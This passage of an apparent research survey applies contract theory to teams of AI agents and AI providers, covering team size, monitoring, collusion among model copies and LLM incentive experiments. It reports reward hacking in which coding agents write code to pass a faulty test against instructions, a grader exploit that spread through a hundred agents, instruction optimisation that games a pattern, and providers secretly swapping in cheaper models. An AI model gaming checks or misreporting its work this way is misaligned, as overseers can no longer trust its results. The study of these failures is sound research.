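and the best bonus at that size is q(γ − 1)/γ. This bonus does not depend on the agents' risk aversion, their costs or the noise. To see why, consider adding 1% more agents. The principal gains 1% from the extra agents, and it should stop when the bonus falls by 1% in response. The noise term rcG(n)σ² grows by γ%, but it is only a part of the denominator in the bonus formula, and its share of the denominator is 1 − b/q. The bonus therefore falls by γ(1 − b/q)%. Setting this equal to 1% gives b = q(γ − 1)/γ.

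If σ² drops to a quarter of its value in the example, the best team size doubles to ten and the bonus stays at q/2. Ray concludes that designers should respond to new conditions by changing the team's size instead of its pay. This could explain why economists have found only weak evidence that employers offer smaller bonuses where performance is harder to measure. Liang, Rajan and Ray (2008) had offered the same explanation for human teams in *Optimal Team Size and Monitoring in Organizations*.

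The bonus is exactly constant only if G is a power function and the principal can hire fractions of an agent. If σ² quadruples in the example, the formula gives a team of 2.5 agents. The principal must instead choose between two agents with a bonus of 0.61q and three with a bonus of 0.41q, so the best bonus can change considerably in small teams.

The best team size also doesn't depend on q. Doubling the project's value doubles the bonus but doesn't change the team's size, whereas it doubled the number of agents worth paying when the principal paid in shares of one joint success.

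### What the limit depends on

In this model, an agent's best effort is b/c whatever the others do, so b/c is a dominant strategy. The limit on team size therefore comes from the assumption that noise grows faster than the team, not from competition between agents.

If the agents' errors are independent, their variances add and G(n) = n. With rcσ² still at 0.04, profit is 2.08 with five agents, 3.57 with ten and 10 with a hundred. It keeps rising toward 12.5 as the team grows, so no finite size is best. When noise grows only a little faster than the team, the best size is finite but can be large, at about 14 agents for γ = 1.5 and about 150 for γ = 1.1.

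Ray justifies the assumption by arguing that larger teams are harder to assess because agents adapt independently and have to coordinate, but does not measure how fast the noise grows. Positively correlated errors would provide a firmer basis. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is nσ²(1 + ρ(n − 1)). *Relational Contracts, Multiple Agents, and Correlated Outputs* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2019) uses this formula for a different kind of contract. With this variance, the best team size in Ray's model is 1/√(ρrcσ²), which is five agents if the errors are perfectly correlated, ten if ρ is 0.25 and fifty if ρ is 0.01.

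Ray states that the results also hold if the principal pays each agent on its own signal instead of a shared one. Team size is then limited only if each agent's signal gets noisier as others join. If the variance stayed the same, every agent would bring in the same profit and the principal would hire as many as it could find.

The contract also requires a negative fixed payment, in effect an entry fee, which limited liability would rule out. With five agents, each receives q/2 per unit of output, so the principal pays out 2.5q for every unit worth q. It expects to pay each agent 1.25 in bonuses (again in units of q²/c) and recovers 1.0 of this through the fee.

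Suppose instead that the fixed payment cannot be negative. Each agent's effort is proportional to its own bonus, so total output depends only on the sum of the bonuses. The principal does best to promise q/2 per unit in total, however many agents share it. Its profit is then 0.25 for any number of agents from one to 49, so five is no longer the best team size.

Risk does not favour small teams in every model. Fu, Subramanian and Venkateswaran (2016), in *Project Characteristics, Incentives, and Team Production*, combine conflicts of interest, free riding and monitoring costs in one model and find that the best team is larger when the project is riskier.

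### What risk aversion could mean for a machine

If the agents did not mind risk, r would be zero, the best bonus would be q at any level of noise, and the principal would want an unlimited number of agents. So the number of agents is limited only if AI agents dislike variation in their pay. Ray suggests they might, because very low payoffs could use up an agent's budget and shut it down.

A limited budget gives an agent a reason to avoid some gambles, but it does not produce the kind of risk aversion the model assumes. A small loss could shut down an agent that is about to run out of funds, but would hardly matter to one with ample reserves. The model assigns both the same risk premium. If the payments go to a company that runs thousands of agents on unrelated tasks, most of the variation averages out before it affects anyone.

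Ray also interprets r as a preference for safety, in which case the model implies that a greater concern for safety leads to smaller teams, and to less monitoring because smaller teams need less of it. But r measures only how much an agent dislikes variation in its own pay, and the model doesn't include accidents or harm to outsiders. An agent with steady pay could still be dangerous, so the result is a poor guide to how many agents it is safe to run together.

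### Adding a supervisor

In an extension of the model, the principal hires a supervisor, possibly another AI system, to improve the measure. If the supervisor supplies m units of monitoring at a cost of k each, the variance falls to G(n)σ²/m. The principal cannot observe the monitoring either, so it gives the supervisor a bonus based on the same measured output.

Monitoring does not raise the supervisor's expected pay. The supervisor monitors because a more precise measure makes its own pay steadier, and this also reduces the risk premiums of all the agents. The agents' best bonus becomes

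b = q − 2cσ√(rkG(n)/n),

and the principal's profit, after paying the supervisor, is nb²/(2c).

In the earlier example, the best team without a supervisor has five agents and earns 1.25. If a unit of monitoring costs 0.1 (in units of q²/c), the best supervised team has 16 agents and earns 1.95. If it costs 0.2, the best one has eight agents and earns only 0.98, so the principal should do without a supervisor. Ray shows that a supervisor is worth hiring only if hiring one makes a larger team optimal, and the formulas imply that with G(n) = n² the team must more than double.

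With a supervisor, the best team size does depend on the value of output. In the example it grows with the square of q, because more valuable output justifies more monitoring. For a team of fixed size, a supervisor helps most when noise is intermediate. With little noise, an automatic measure is good enough, and with a great deal, the supervisor is too expensive to motivate. Ray also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best agents.

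All of this depends on the supervisor being risk-averse. A risk-neutral supervisor would do no monitoring, however large its bonus, because monitoring would cost it k per unit and bring it no benefit. Hiring more supervisors could bring back free riding. *Performance monitoring by managerial teams* (Liang, Rajan and Ray, 2016) weighs this problem against the possible benefits of monitoring together.

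### Catching one idle agent

*Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) reaches a stronger conclusion about small teams by treating the principal's problem as a statistical test. Each agent either works or shirks, and the principal sees only the team's total output, with some noise. If the total falls below a threshold, the principal penalises the whole team.

The threat must be strong enough that no agent slacks off. Every penalty the principal then imposes is a mistake caused by bad luck, but the principal must still impose it, or the threat would not be credible. The agents need compensation for these mistaken penalties, so a good contract makes them rare.

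Suppose that slackening lowers an agent's output by two standard deviations of the noise in one agent's output. The principal sets the threshold so that a team with one idle agent has a 50% chance of a penalty. The chance of penalising a team in which everyone works is then:

| Agents | Independent luck | Luck shared by the whole team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 8% | 16% |
| 4 | 16% | 31% |
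| 16 | 31% | 45% |

Larger teams do worse even when luck is independent, because one idle agent's effect on the average shrinks in proportion to team size, while the noise in the average shrinks only with the square root of team size. The average does become more precise as the team grows, but not fast enough to offset the smaller effect of each agent.

Similarly, in Ray's model with independent errors, the principal's profit per agent falls from 0.48 with one agent to 0.36 with ten, although its total profit rises. Rasmusen and Zenger conclude that a team of one is the cheapest to motivate. They argue that larger teams exist because other economies of scale outweigh this disadvantage.

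Their result requires penalties that hurt the agents more than they benefit the principal, and a limit on how severe those penalties can be. Without that limit, a team of any size could come close to the efficient outcome by using enormous penalties that it almost never had to impose.

Rasmusen and Zenger compared the theory with 1979 data on American workers from the Current Population Survey. If large firms find it hard to tie pay to output, they should base pay more on visible characteristics such as years of service. At the average length of service, about eight years, an extra year was associated with 1.26% more pay in firms with fewer than 25 employees and 1.59% more in firms with at least 1,000. Visible characteristics explained 36% of the variation in log wages in the smallest firms and 40% to 45% in the four larger size categories.

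The theory also predicts more effort in small firms. Full-time employees who were not paid by the hour worked 2.4 hours a week more in the smallest firms than in the largest. The theory predicts no difference for hourly workers, because the employer already measures their time. But those in the smallest firms still worked 0.85 hours more, so something other than the theory may explain about a third of the 2.4 hours. Large firms also pay more on average, contrary to the theory. These data are only loosely connected to the model, because a large firm is rarely a single team with one measurable output.

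### Noise when bonuses have a ceiling

Noise can also limit the size of a team whose members do not mind risk. Kvaløy and Olsen study relational contracts, which are promises that no court can enforce. The principal pays a promised bonus only if the bonus is worth less than the future business it would lose by breaking the promise, and this limits the bonuses it can credibly promise.

When the principal sees only total output, its best contract pays every agent the largest credible bonus if the total exceeds its expected level. The increase in an agent's chance of the bonus from extra effort is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the total. Agents in a noisier team therefore have less reason to work, and the principal cannot compensate by raising the bonus, which is already at its maximum. This mechanism is more plausible for AI agents than Ray's, because it requires a cap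 on payments but not risk aversion.

The table shows each agent's incentive to work relative to that of a lone agent, if all receive the same bonus.

| Agents | Correlation of 0.5 | No correlation | Correlation of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 1.00 |

The true decline in the first two columns is steeper, because agents who work less create less future business, which further lowers the ceiling on bonuses.

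When the agents' outputs are negatively correlated, their errors partly cancel out. The correlation could be negative if the agents compete for the same resources, or if they are specialists who serve different kinds of customer. Kvaløy and Olsen conclude that the best team then has either two members or as many as possible. That maximum may be small, since no more than eleven outputs can all have a correlation of −0.1 with each other.

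Hiring more agents is much more attractive if the principal can see each agent's output. The best contract is then a contest that pays a single bonus to the agent with the highest output, provided that this output exceeds what the principal would expect given the other agents' results. If outputs are independent, each agent works harder as the number of agents grows.

The improvement comes from a larger bonus, because the principal can back one payment with the value of its future business with all the agents. If that business is worth the same amount per agent, a principal with ten agents can offer a bonus ten times as large as it could with one. Each agent is less likely to win, but its incentive to work is still about 3.9 times that of a lone agent.

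A principal may still prefer not to see individual outputs. *Teams and Tournaments in Relational Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen, 2013) considers agents who can bargain over their output if the contract breaks down. After a breakdown, each agent would have less reason to work if only the total were visible. Everyone would therefore lose more from a breakdown, so the principal can credibly promise larger bonuses.

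### Comparing agents who face the same shock

Correlated errors make the total of agents' results noisier but comparisons between them more informative. Suppose a shared shock, such as an unusually hard batch of tasks, causes four fifths of the variance in each agent's result, so two agents' results have a correlation of 0.8. If each result has a variance of 1, their total has a variance of 3.6, because the shock affects both results.

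If the principal can see both results, it can instead pay the first agent on that agent's result minus 0.8 times the amount by which the second agent beat expectations. The variance of this measure is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, a tenth of the variance of the total. Economists call this relative performance evaluation. Holmstrom defended this use of comparison when he called competition itself worthless.

With n agents, the variance that remains after the best such comparison is 1 − (n − 1)ρ²/(1 + (n − 2)ρ). Substituting this variance for G(n)σ² in Ray's bonus formula, with rc = 1, gives the effect on the first agent. The amounts in the third and fifth columns are in units of q²/c.

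| Agents compared | Variance left | Risk premium for a bonus of q/2 | Best bonus (× q) | Profit from the first agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.74 | 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.036 | 0.78 | 0.388 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.80 | 0.401 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.028 | 0.82 | 0.409 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.83 | 0.417 |

With a second agent for comparison, the principal pays the first a 64% smaller risk premium for the same bonus. Profit from the first agent rises by 0.118, about 70% of the gain from unlimited comparisons. A third agent adds only 0.020 and a fourth 0.008. If the extra agents' output were useful only for comparison and each cost 0.05 to run, the principal should use two agents, one to do the work and one as a benchmark. If their output is useful in itself, the principal would want them anyway, and better measurement is an extra benefit.

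Comparing an agent with one other removes a share ρ of the noise they share, where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' noise. The gain from adding more agents therefore fades quickly only when agents face very similar conditions. With a correlation of 0.2, a second agent reduces the variance from 1 to 0.96, and ten agents reduce it to 0.86.

Comparing agents also gives them reasons to collude and to sabotage each other. In the two-agent example, an agent that works less on its own loses the full bonus on the lost output, but if both cut back equally, each loses only a fifth as much. Two agents that could coordinate would therefore supply only a fifth of the effort. Each agent also gains 0.8 of its bonus rate for every unit it cuts from the other's output, which could make sabotage more profitable than work.

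## Whether AI agents respond as the models assume

The models so far assume that each agent plays a best response to its contract and to the other agents. Most also assume that when a contract has several equilibria, the agents settle on the one the principal prefers. AI agents may do neither, and agents that run on the same AI model may not even decide separately.

### Guaranteeing effort

Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, distinguishes between judging a contract by the equilibrium that is best for the principal and judging it by the one that is worst. When efforts are hidden, the difference between the two depends on whether they are substitutes or complements.

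When agents' efforts are substitutes, the smallest bonuses that make it an equilibrium for everyone to work can also make it the only equilibrium, as Hatakeyama (2025) shows in *Incentives and discrimination*. A bonus that motivates an agent when all its colleagues work is more than enough when some of them idle, because the agent's own effort then matters more.

When agents' efforts are complements, a contract under which everyone may work can also result in nobody working, as the section on joint pay showed. With two agents, the principal can rule this out by overpaying one of them. *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) studies the general problem and finds that the cheapest contract that guarantees everyone works can require unequal pay for identical agents who do identical work. Under that contract, every agent must receive a different amount if and only if each additional worker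 adds more to the chance of success than the one before.

*Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) illustrates this with two workers whose tasks must both succeed for the project to succeed. Suppose effort costs 1, and a task always succeeds if its worker works and half the time otherwise. If the other worker works, working raises the project's chance of success from 1/2 to 1, so a bonus of 2 for the project's success is enough. If the other idles, working raises it only from 1/4 to 1/2, so the bonus must be 4. Offering 2 to each leaves an equilibrium in which both idle. The firm therefore offers the first worker slightly more than 4, which makes working worthwhile whatever the second does, and offers the second slightly more than 2.

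Halac and colleagues show that the firm can pay less by keeping its offers private. If each worker thinks the two of them are equally likely to be the one with the guaranteed incentive, a bonus of about 2.67 is enough for each. The total falls from 6 to 5.33, and the workers receive equal pay.

The cost of a guarantee rises quickly with the number of agents. The table extends the example to larger teams in which every task must succeed.

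| Agents | Total bonus if agents choose the good equilibrium | Guaranteed, public offers | Guaranteed, private offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 | 10.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 | 25.8 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 | 100.1 |

With public offers, each new agent more than doubles the total payment, because the first agent must be willing to work even if all the others idle. If a project needs five agents and the principal trusts them to coordinate, hiring them is worthwhile once success is worth about 10. If the principal wants a guarantee that they will work, success must be worth about 27 with private offers and 64 with public ones.

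The totals in the last column are n²c/(1 − pⁿ), where c is the cost of effort and p is the chance that an idle agent's task succeeds. Hatakeyama finds a general minimum close to this. He lets the firm choose how its agents' efforts combine, provided the project is certain to succeed if they all work, and finds that the firm still can't guarantee the work of n agents for less than n²c. With three agents and an effort cost of 10, the minimum is 90, and his examples of other ways to combine their efforts cost between 180 and 225.

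This removes the earlier exception for complements. In that section's example, ten agents who were all essential, each with a cost of 0.01, left the principal 0.9 out of a success worth 1. A guarantee would cost at least 100 × 0.01 = 1, which leaves the principal nothing. The square-root ceiling for substitutes therefore also applies to complements when the principal requires a guarantee.

Halac and colleagues show that private offers lose their advantage if agents can prove to each other what they have been promised. AI agents that share files or can read each other's instructions might do this easily.

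### Random and coordinated effort

Agents might also settle on an equilibrium in which some of them work only part of the time. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a principal can gain from this.

In their example, a project is worth 180 if one of two agents works and 200 if both do, and effort costs 1. To make both work all the time, the principal must give each a share of 1/20, and it keeps 180. If it pays only one agent, it keeps 179. But if the principal gives each agent a share of 1/36, there is an equilibrium in which each works 90% of the time. Because each agent is sometimes idle, the other's work adds 36 on average instead of 20, so a smaller share is enough to motivate it. The principal then keeps 183.6 on average.

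The same contract has another equilibrium in which one agent always works and the other never does. That leaves the principal only 170, so the gain depends on which equilibrium the agents reach.

A principal who can give the agents private instructions can do slightly better. Suppose that 72% of the time it tells both to work, and otherwise it tells only one, chosen at random. An agent told to work can't be sure that the other is working too, so a share of about 1/46 is enough to motivate it, and the principal keeps about 186. This plan is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that each agent does best to follow it given what that agent has been told.

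In a coarse correlated equilibrium, an agent need only prefer following its instructions to committing to any one action before it hears them. This weaker concept is relevant to AI because agents that learn by trial and error typically end up behaving this way.

When the agents are substitutes, Dütting and colleagues prove that none of these equilibria can improve on the best ordinary contract by more than a constant factor, however many agents there are. This settles a conjecture that Babaioff and colleagues made in 2010. When the agents are complements and each can only work or idle, there is no gain. When efforts are a mixture of the two, the gain has no upper limit as a ratio, but it can be small in absolute terms. In the four-agent example that proves there is no limit, the principal earns nothing in any ordinary equilibrium and about 0.02 in a randomised one, on a project worth about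 2.2.

They also show that a principal whose agents are substitutes can adjust any contract so that every coarse correlated equilibrium gives it at least a fixed fraction of what it expected. The fraction can be small, and is 1/68 in one part of the proof.

None of this makes large teams much more attractive. In the example above, the principal still pays two agents, but the average number at work falls from 2 to 1.8 and then to 1.72. In the earlier example, one agent gave a 0.5 chance of success, two gave 0.75, and effort cost 0.1. The best plan that uses both agents there leaves the principal 0.3, compared with 0.4 from paying one agent.

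### Side deals and copies

Whether collusion hurts the principal depends on the pay scheme, although economists usually treat it as a threat. In the example from the section on joint pay, ten agents each add 0.1 to the chance of success at a cost of 0.01. If they decide separately, the principal should pay five of them and keeps 0.25. If they can observe each other's effort and enforce an agreement, the group compares the cost of each member's effort with what it adds to everyone's pay. Promising the group a total share of 0.1 is then enough to make all ten work, and the principal keeps 0.9, as much as if it could observe effort itself.

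Side deals can also make a second agent worth paying when the agents are substitutes. In the example where the chance of success is 0.5 with one agent working and 0.75 with two, and each agent's cost is 0.1, a pair that acts as one needs a total share of 0.4. This leaves the principal 0.45, compared with 0.4 when it hires a single agent.

In a contest, acting together has the opposite effect. Entrants who agree to do nothing still share the prize. If they meet only once, each could break the agreement and win with a token effort, but repeated contests can sustain it. If n entrants in a lottery contest do almost nothing until someone cheats, and then compete normally in every later contest, the agreement holds when each values the next contest at n/(n + 1) or more of the current one. This is 67% for two entrants, 83% for five and 91% for ten. Collusion is therefore easiest with two entrants,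 the number that several contest models recommend, so a principal who runs contests repeatedly has a reason to invite more.

Extra entrants don't solve the problem if they are copies of one AI model. A copy might reason that the others will choose whatever effort it chooses. In a contest, it would then expect a 1/n chance of winning however hard it worked, so its best choice would be to do nothing. Under joint pay, it would be willing to work for a much smaller share, since it would expect all the copies to work or idle together. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether an agent should reason this way. But even copies that don't are likely to make similar choices when given the same instructions.

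For a principal with many copies, joint pay may therefore work better than the standard models predict, and contests may work worse. Comparing agents is also risky because they can cut back together. In the earlier example of two agents who face the same shock, agents who did this supplied only a fifth of the effort. Pay for each agent's own measured result should work neither better nor worse than predicted, provided that agents can't influence each other's results.

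### What language models do when effort is costly

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmstrom's team problem into a text game and runs it on 18 models, 14 of them with open weights. In the basic version, two agents each choose among several options. The option that looks best is unsafe, but only the other agent can discover this, by paying 0.10 and giving up a task that would earn it 0.35. It can then post an anonymous warning. Each agent earns 0.15 for making the best safe choice in its own case and 0.50 if both agents do so.

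The hidden effort is checking on the other agent's behalf. If warnings are accurate and both agents depend on them, each earns 0.55 when both check and 0.35 when neither does. If only one checks, it earns -0.10 and the other earns 0.50. Both checking and neither checking are equilibria, but checking is risky because it is worthwhile only if the other agent checks at least 90% of the time.

The models behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol checked every time, and its teams always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 checked 90% of the time and succeeded in 78% of games. Fable 5 checked 27% of the time and never succeeded. A program that chose valid moves at random succeeded 12% of the time, and only three of the fourteen open-weight models did better. Some of these failures had nothing to do with incentives. Mistral NeMo, for example, gave validly formatted answers only 7% of the time, so low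 effort may show only that a model couldn't follow the rules.

Malenfant then varied the cost of checking. Mutual checking is an equilibrium only up to a cost of 0.15. Between 0.15 and 0.30, both agents would still be better off if both checked, but each would gain by stopping.

| Cost of checking | GPT-5.6 Sol checks | Claude Opus 4.8 checks | Fable 5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 56% |
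| 0.10 | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 99% | 87% | 6% |
| 0.20 | 78% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.30 | 70% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 13% | 0% |

All three checked less as the cost of checking rose, as expected. But Sol usually kept checking at costs where a purely self-interested agent would have stopped, and its behaviour changed most sharply once the cost passed 0.30, above which checking no longer benefits the pair. Fable largely stopped checking at costs where mutual checking was still an equilibrium.

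These games don't show what each model predicted the other would do. In a second experiment, Malenfant removed this uncertainty by scripting the partner's moves, and varied the agent's own share of the team reward. A self-interested agent should check when its share exceeds 0.35 plus the cost of checking. Each of five models made 3,015 decisions. Sol switched to checking almost exactly at this threshold, with an average error of 0.013 in the share. It never checked when its share was 0.05 below the threshold and always checked when its share was 0.05 above it. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra was nearly as precise, with an average error of 0.024.

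Fable, by contrast, checked in 98% of the cases where checking lowered its own payoff, and Opus did so in 46%. Both models answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in their explanations they sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice. Standard contract theory would overstate what a principal must pay such agents. But a principal could not safely rely on this behavior, since Fable rarely checked at the same costs when its partner was another model.

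In an experiment that Malenfant summarises, Kirshner, Pan and Wu (2025) had language models act as principals, who chose a type of contract, and as agents, who chose how much costly effort to supply. The principals preferred enforceable incentive contracts to contracts based on trust. When the models deliberated more, their behaviour moved closer to the theoretical equilibrium, so the theory may fit models that reason at length better than models that answer at once. But Malenfant also cites work by Phelps and Russell in which telling a model to be selfish or altruistic changed how much it cooperated. A principal who doesn't write an agent's instructions may therefore not know how it will respond to pay.

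### When a reward finds a shortcut

A developer can also change an agent's behaviour by training it or rewriting its instructions to earn a higher score. The score then works much like a contract. Malenfant automatically improved the models' instructions for the game. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22% to 100%, but checking fell from 51% to almost zero.

With the new instructions, Muse had relied on a pattern in the basic game, where the unsafe option always looks best and an agent can succeed by choosing the second best. When Malenfant made safety independent of how good an option looked, success with the new instructions fell to 12.5%. When he made the worst-looking option unsafe, it fell to zero. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89% and 100% of the time in those two versions. A principal who saw only the first results would have thought that the new instructions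 had solved the problem.

Malenfant's remedy resembles paying each agent for its marginal contribution. His method replays each game with and without the check, and with the danger hidden behind either of each agent's two best-looking options. Two agents give four arrangements, and the method credits a check only if it improves the result by more than it costs in all four. With instructions produced this way, Muse checked every time and its teams always succeeded in all three versions of the game.

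The new instructions also led to wasted effort. In the version where the worst-looking option was unsafe, only 7% of Muse's checks improved the result after costs, because an agent that ignored warnings would usually have made the right choice anyway. Rewarding an agent's contribution in training does not ensure that it will recognise when its effort is no longer useful.

### Lost effort and lost coordination

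A larger team can do worse because its members work less, or because more of them have to choose correctly. Malenfant's experiments with two to ten agents can separate these two causes. The agents form a ring in which each can check only the next agent's case, and the team succeeds only if everyone chooses correctly. Checking is a best response only if the other agents are likely enough to check too. The second column of the table shows how likely each of them must be to check, assuming they decide independently.

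| Agents | Needed from each other agent | Sol: checks, team success | Opus: checks, team success | Nemotron: checks, team success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.0% | 100%, 100% | 90%, 78% | 37%, 16% |
| 3 | 94.9% | 100%, 100% | 74%, 31% | 46%, 13% |
| 5 | 97.4% | 97%, 87% | 38%, 2% | 41%, 0% |
| 10 | 98.8% | 96%, 69% | 15%, 0% | 44%, 0% |

As the team grew, Opus mainly put in less effort. Its rate of checking fell from 90% to 15%, and it switched to the task that paid it individually. This is consistent with a cautious best response, because checking is wasted if even one other agent fails to check. The reward for success grew with the team, so the formal incentive for everyone to check was the same at every size, but each agent had to trust the others more in a larger team.

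Sol's agents barely reduced their effort as the team grew. In teams of ten, each agent checked 96% of the time, but the team succeeded in only 69% of games. That is close to the 66% chance (0.96¹⁰) that ten independent agents would all check. At those rates, a self-interested agent would have lost about 0.10 on average by checking, so Sol's agents worked harder than the theory predicts. Nemotron's effort also didn't fall with team size, but it was too low for a large team ever to succeed.

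Better pay might have helped Opus, but Sol's main problem was that the task allowed no mistakes. The principal could have a second agent repeat each check, or redesign the task so that one mistake doesn't ruin the result. Using copies might also help if they always act alike. The required probability would then stay at 90% for a team of any size, because anyone who knew one agent's choice could infer all the others'.

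Coordination losses matter even when nobody is paid, because extra agents use computing power that a single agent could have used. A fair comparison gives the single agent the same total computing power as the team. Suppose that ten agents each do a tenth of a job, all ten parts must be right, and each agent succeeds 96% of the time. The team succeeds 66% of the time, so a single agent is better if it succeeds more often than that. If the job instead needs only one correct answer and the principal can recognise it, ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each succeed 89% of the time. A single agent is then better only if it succeeds more than 89% of the time.

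### Cheating that spreads

Agents in a team may also cheat, either because they are rewarded for it or because they copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with several tests, one of which was faulty. Agents could stay honest by reporting the fault or accepting that they failed the test, or they could cheat by writing code specifically to pass it, which the instructions forbade.

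In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, 33% of the agents in teams cheated, although the file was still empty.

Vaid traced the teams' greater dishonesty to one sentence in their instructions, rather than to working in a team. The sentence stated that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 out of 68 cheated. The sentence described what the principal would reward, and many agents responded to that reward instead of the rule against cheating, much as contract theory would predict.

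Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind research run in which cheating spread from one agent to others. A hundred agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems and recorded what they learned in a shared library. After about an hour, they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through the library and the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems. DeepMind reported that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

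This contagion gives the principal a reason to limit how many agents can see each other's work, even if each agent is cheap and none of them free rides. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of discovering a cheat alone, and everyone who sees a cheat copies it. If a hundred agents work separately, on average 1% of them cheat. If they all share one library, there is a 63% chance that at least one finds the cheat and all of them adopt it. Splitting them into ten separate groups of ten would reduce the expected share of agents that cheat to about 10%, but useful discoveries would also stay within the group that made them.

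## Paying several AI developers or providers

A buyer of AI services sees the output and the bill, but not which model the provider ran, how much computing power it used or how thoroughly it tested the model for safety. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) calls the result a market failure, because a provider can save money by secretly running a cheaper model when the buyer wants the best one.

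### How pricing affects hidden effort

Suppose a provider charges by the token. The tokens for a job sell for 5, the advertised model costs 3 to run and a cheaper model would cost 1. The provider can raise its profit from 2 to 4 either by secretly using the cheaper model or by keeping the advertised model and making the answer twice as long. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) warn in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning* that such padding will be harder to detect in AI agents, because much of their work happens in background files that the client never sees. A flat subscription fee of 5 removes the reward for padding, since the provider would lose 1 on the longer answer, but using the cheaper model would still raise its profit to 4.

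*Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) gives a possible example of a change in hidden effort. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse at complex engineering tasks, and its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to two design changes. The model now set its own thinking time, and the default effort setting was medium. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that such changes raise the provider's profit. They also reduce waiting times, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic deliberately cut corners.

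The alternative is to pay for outcomes. Amazon's 2026 guidance on AI agents, for example, suggests paying an AI recruiter a set amount for each candidate it successfully screens and each hire. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen think how widely such pricing spreads will depend on the market. If providers compete mainly on performance, they may keep charging for computing power. If a few providers dominate, only buyers with market power can negotiate outcome-based terms. Outcome-based pricing could also spread simply because customers like it.

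Paying for outcomes works badly for safety, because serious accidents are rare. Suppose safety testing costs a developer 1 and lowers the yearly chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. If the buyer pays a bonus for each accident-free year, the bonus must be at least 1/0.01 = 100 to motivate the testing. A developer that tests then expects to receive 99, but 98 of that is rent, because it could expect 98 without testing. A buyer with three developers would pay that rent three times. If the buyer could check the testing directly, it could pay each developer about 1.

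### Getting a provider to run the stronger model

In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a provider that secretly chooses both an AI model and the number of tokens to spend on each task. The buyer sees only the percentage of answers that are correct and pays the provider a share α of their value.

With x tokens, accuracy is M(1 − e^(−kx)), which rises towards a ceiling of M at a speed that depends on k. Each token costs the provider c, and the provider receives a share α of the value. It adds tokens until another would cost more than it brings in, which gives an accuracy of M(1 − τ/α), where τ = c/(Mk) is the smallest share at which the provider will spend any tokens. The buyer keeps the remaining 1 − α, so for a given model it does best by paying the provider a share of √τ.

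The share also affects which model the provider runs. The provider switches to a stronger model only above a threshold share, where its part of the extra value covers the higher cost. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to small open-weight models on mathematics problems, allowing for the tokens a model uses before it gets anything right. In one pair, two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, the weaker model levels off at 50% accuracy and the stronger one at 82%. Sreenivas and Larson set the stronger model's cost per token at four times the weaker one's.

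The threshold share for this pair is 0.367. The fitted figures imply that a share just below it buys about 47% accuracy and a share just above it buys about 70%. If each percentage point is worth 1, the buyer's best offer for the weaker model is a share of about 0.14, which leaves the buyer 37. The buyer does better by paying 0.367 for the stronger model and keeping 45. If the buyer could dictate the provider's choices and pay only the cost, it would keep 62.

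To test the theory, Sreenivas and Larson let a learning algorithm choose the provider's model and number of tokens over 2,000 rounds. It switched to the stronger Llama model at a share of 0.409 instead of the predicted 0.367, and for most other pairs it came within about 15% of the prediction. An algorithm in the buyer's role also learned to offer close to the best share. When a more capable language model made the provider's choices, it usually picked the right model but not the right number of tokens. For one pair, the stronger model wasn't worth running even at a share of 100%.

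These experiments had one provider. Suppose instead that a buyer gives equal batches of problems to two providers, each of whom can run either Llama model. If the buyer pays each provider for its own batch, it can offer each 0.367 of that batch's value and keep 89. If the buyer sees only their combined accuracy, it must offer each provider 0.367 of the combined value to get the stronger model from both, and it keeps only 37. It would keep 65 if it offered each about 0.10 and accepted the weaker model from both. A buyer who pays on a joint result may therefore get worse models as it adds providers.

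Sreenivas and Larson also assume that checking an answer costs nothing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* drops this assumption, and Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe one of its experiments. A provider could run GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The buyer could see the length of an answer for free, or pay for a reference answer from a more advanced model. Under the best contract, the buyer paid $0.03 for any long answer without further checks, but compared short answers with the reference and paid $0.47 for the good ones. The buyer's payoff was 14% higher than under the best simpler contract, which paid for length alone. But the calculation treats each model's usual answer length as fixed, and a provider that knew the terms could write longer answers.

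### Customers who can leave

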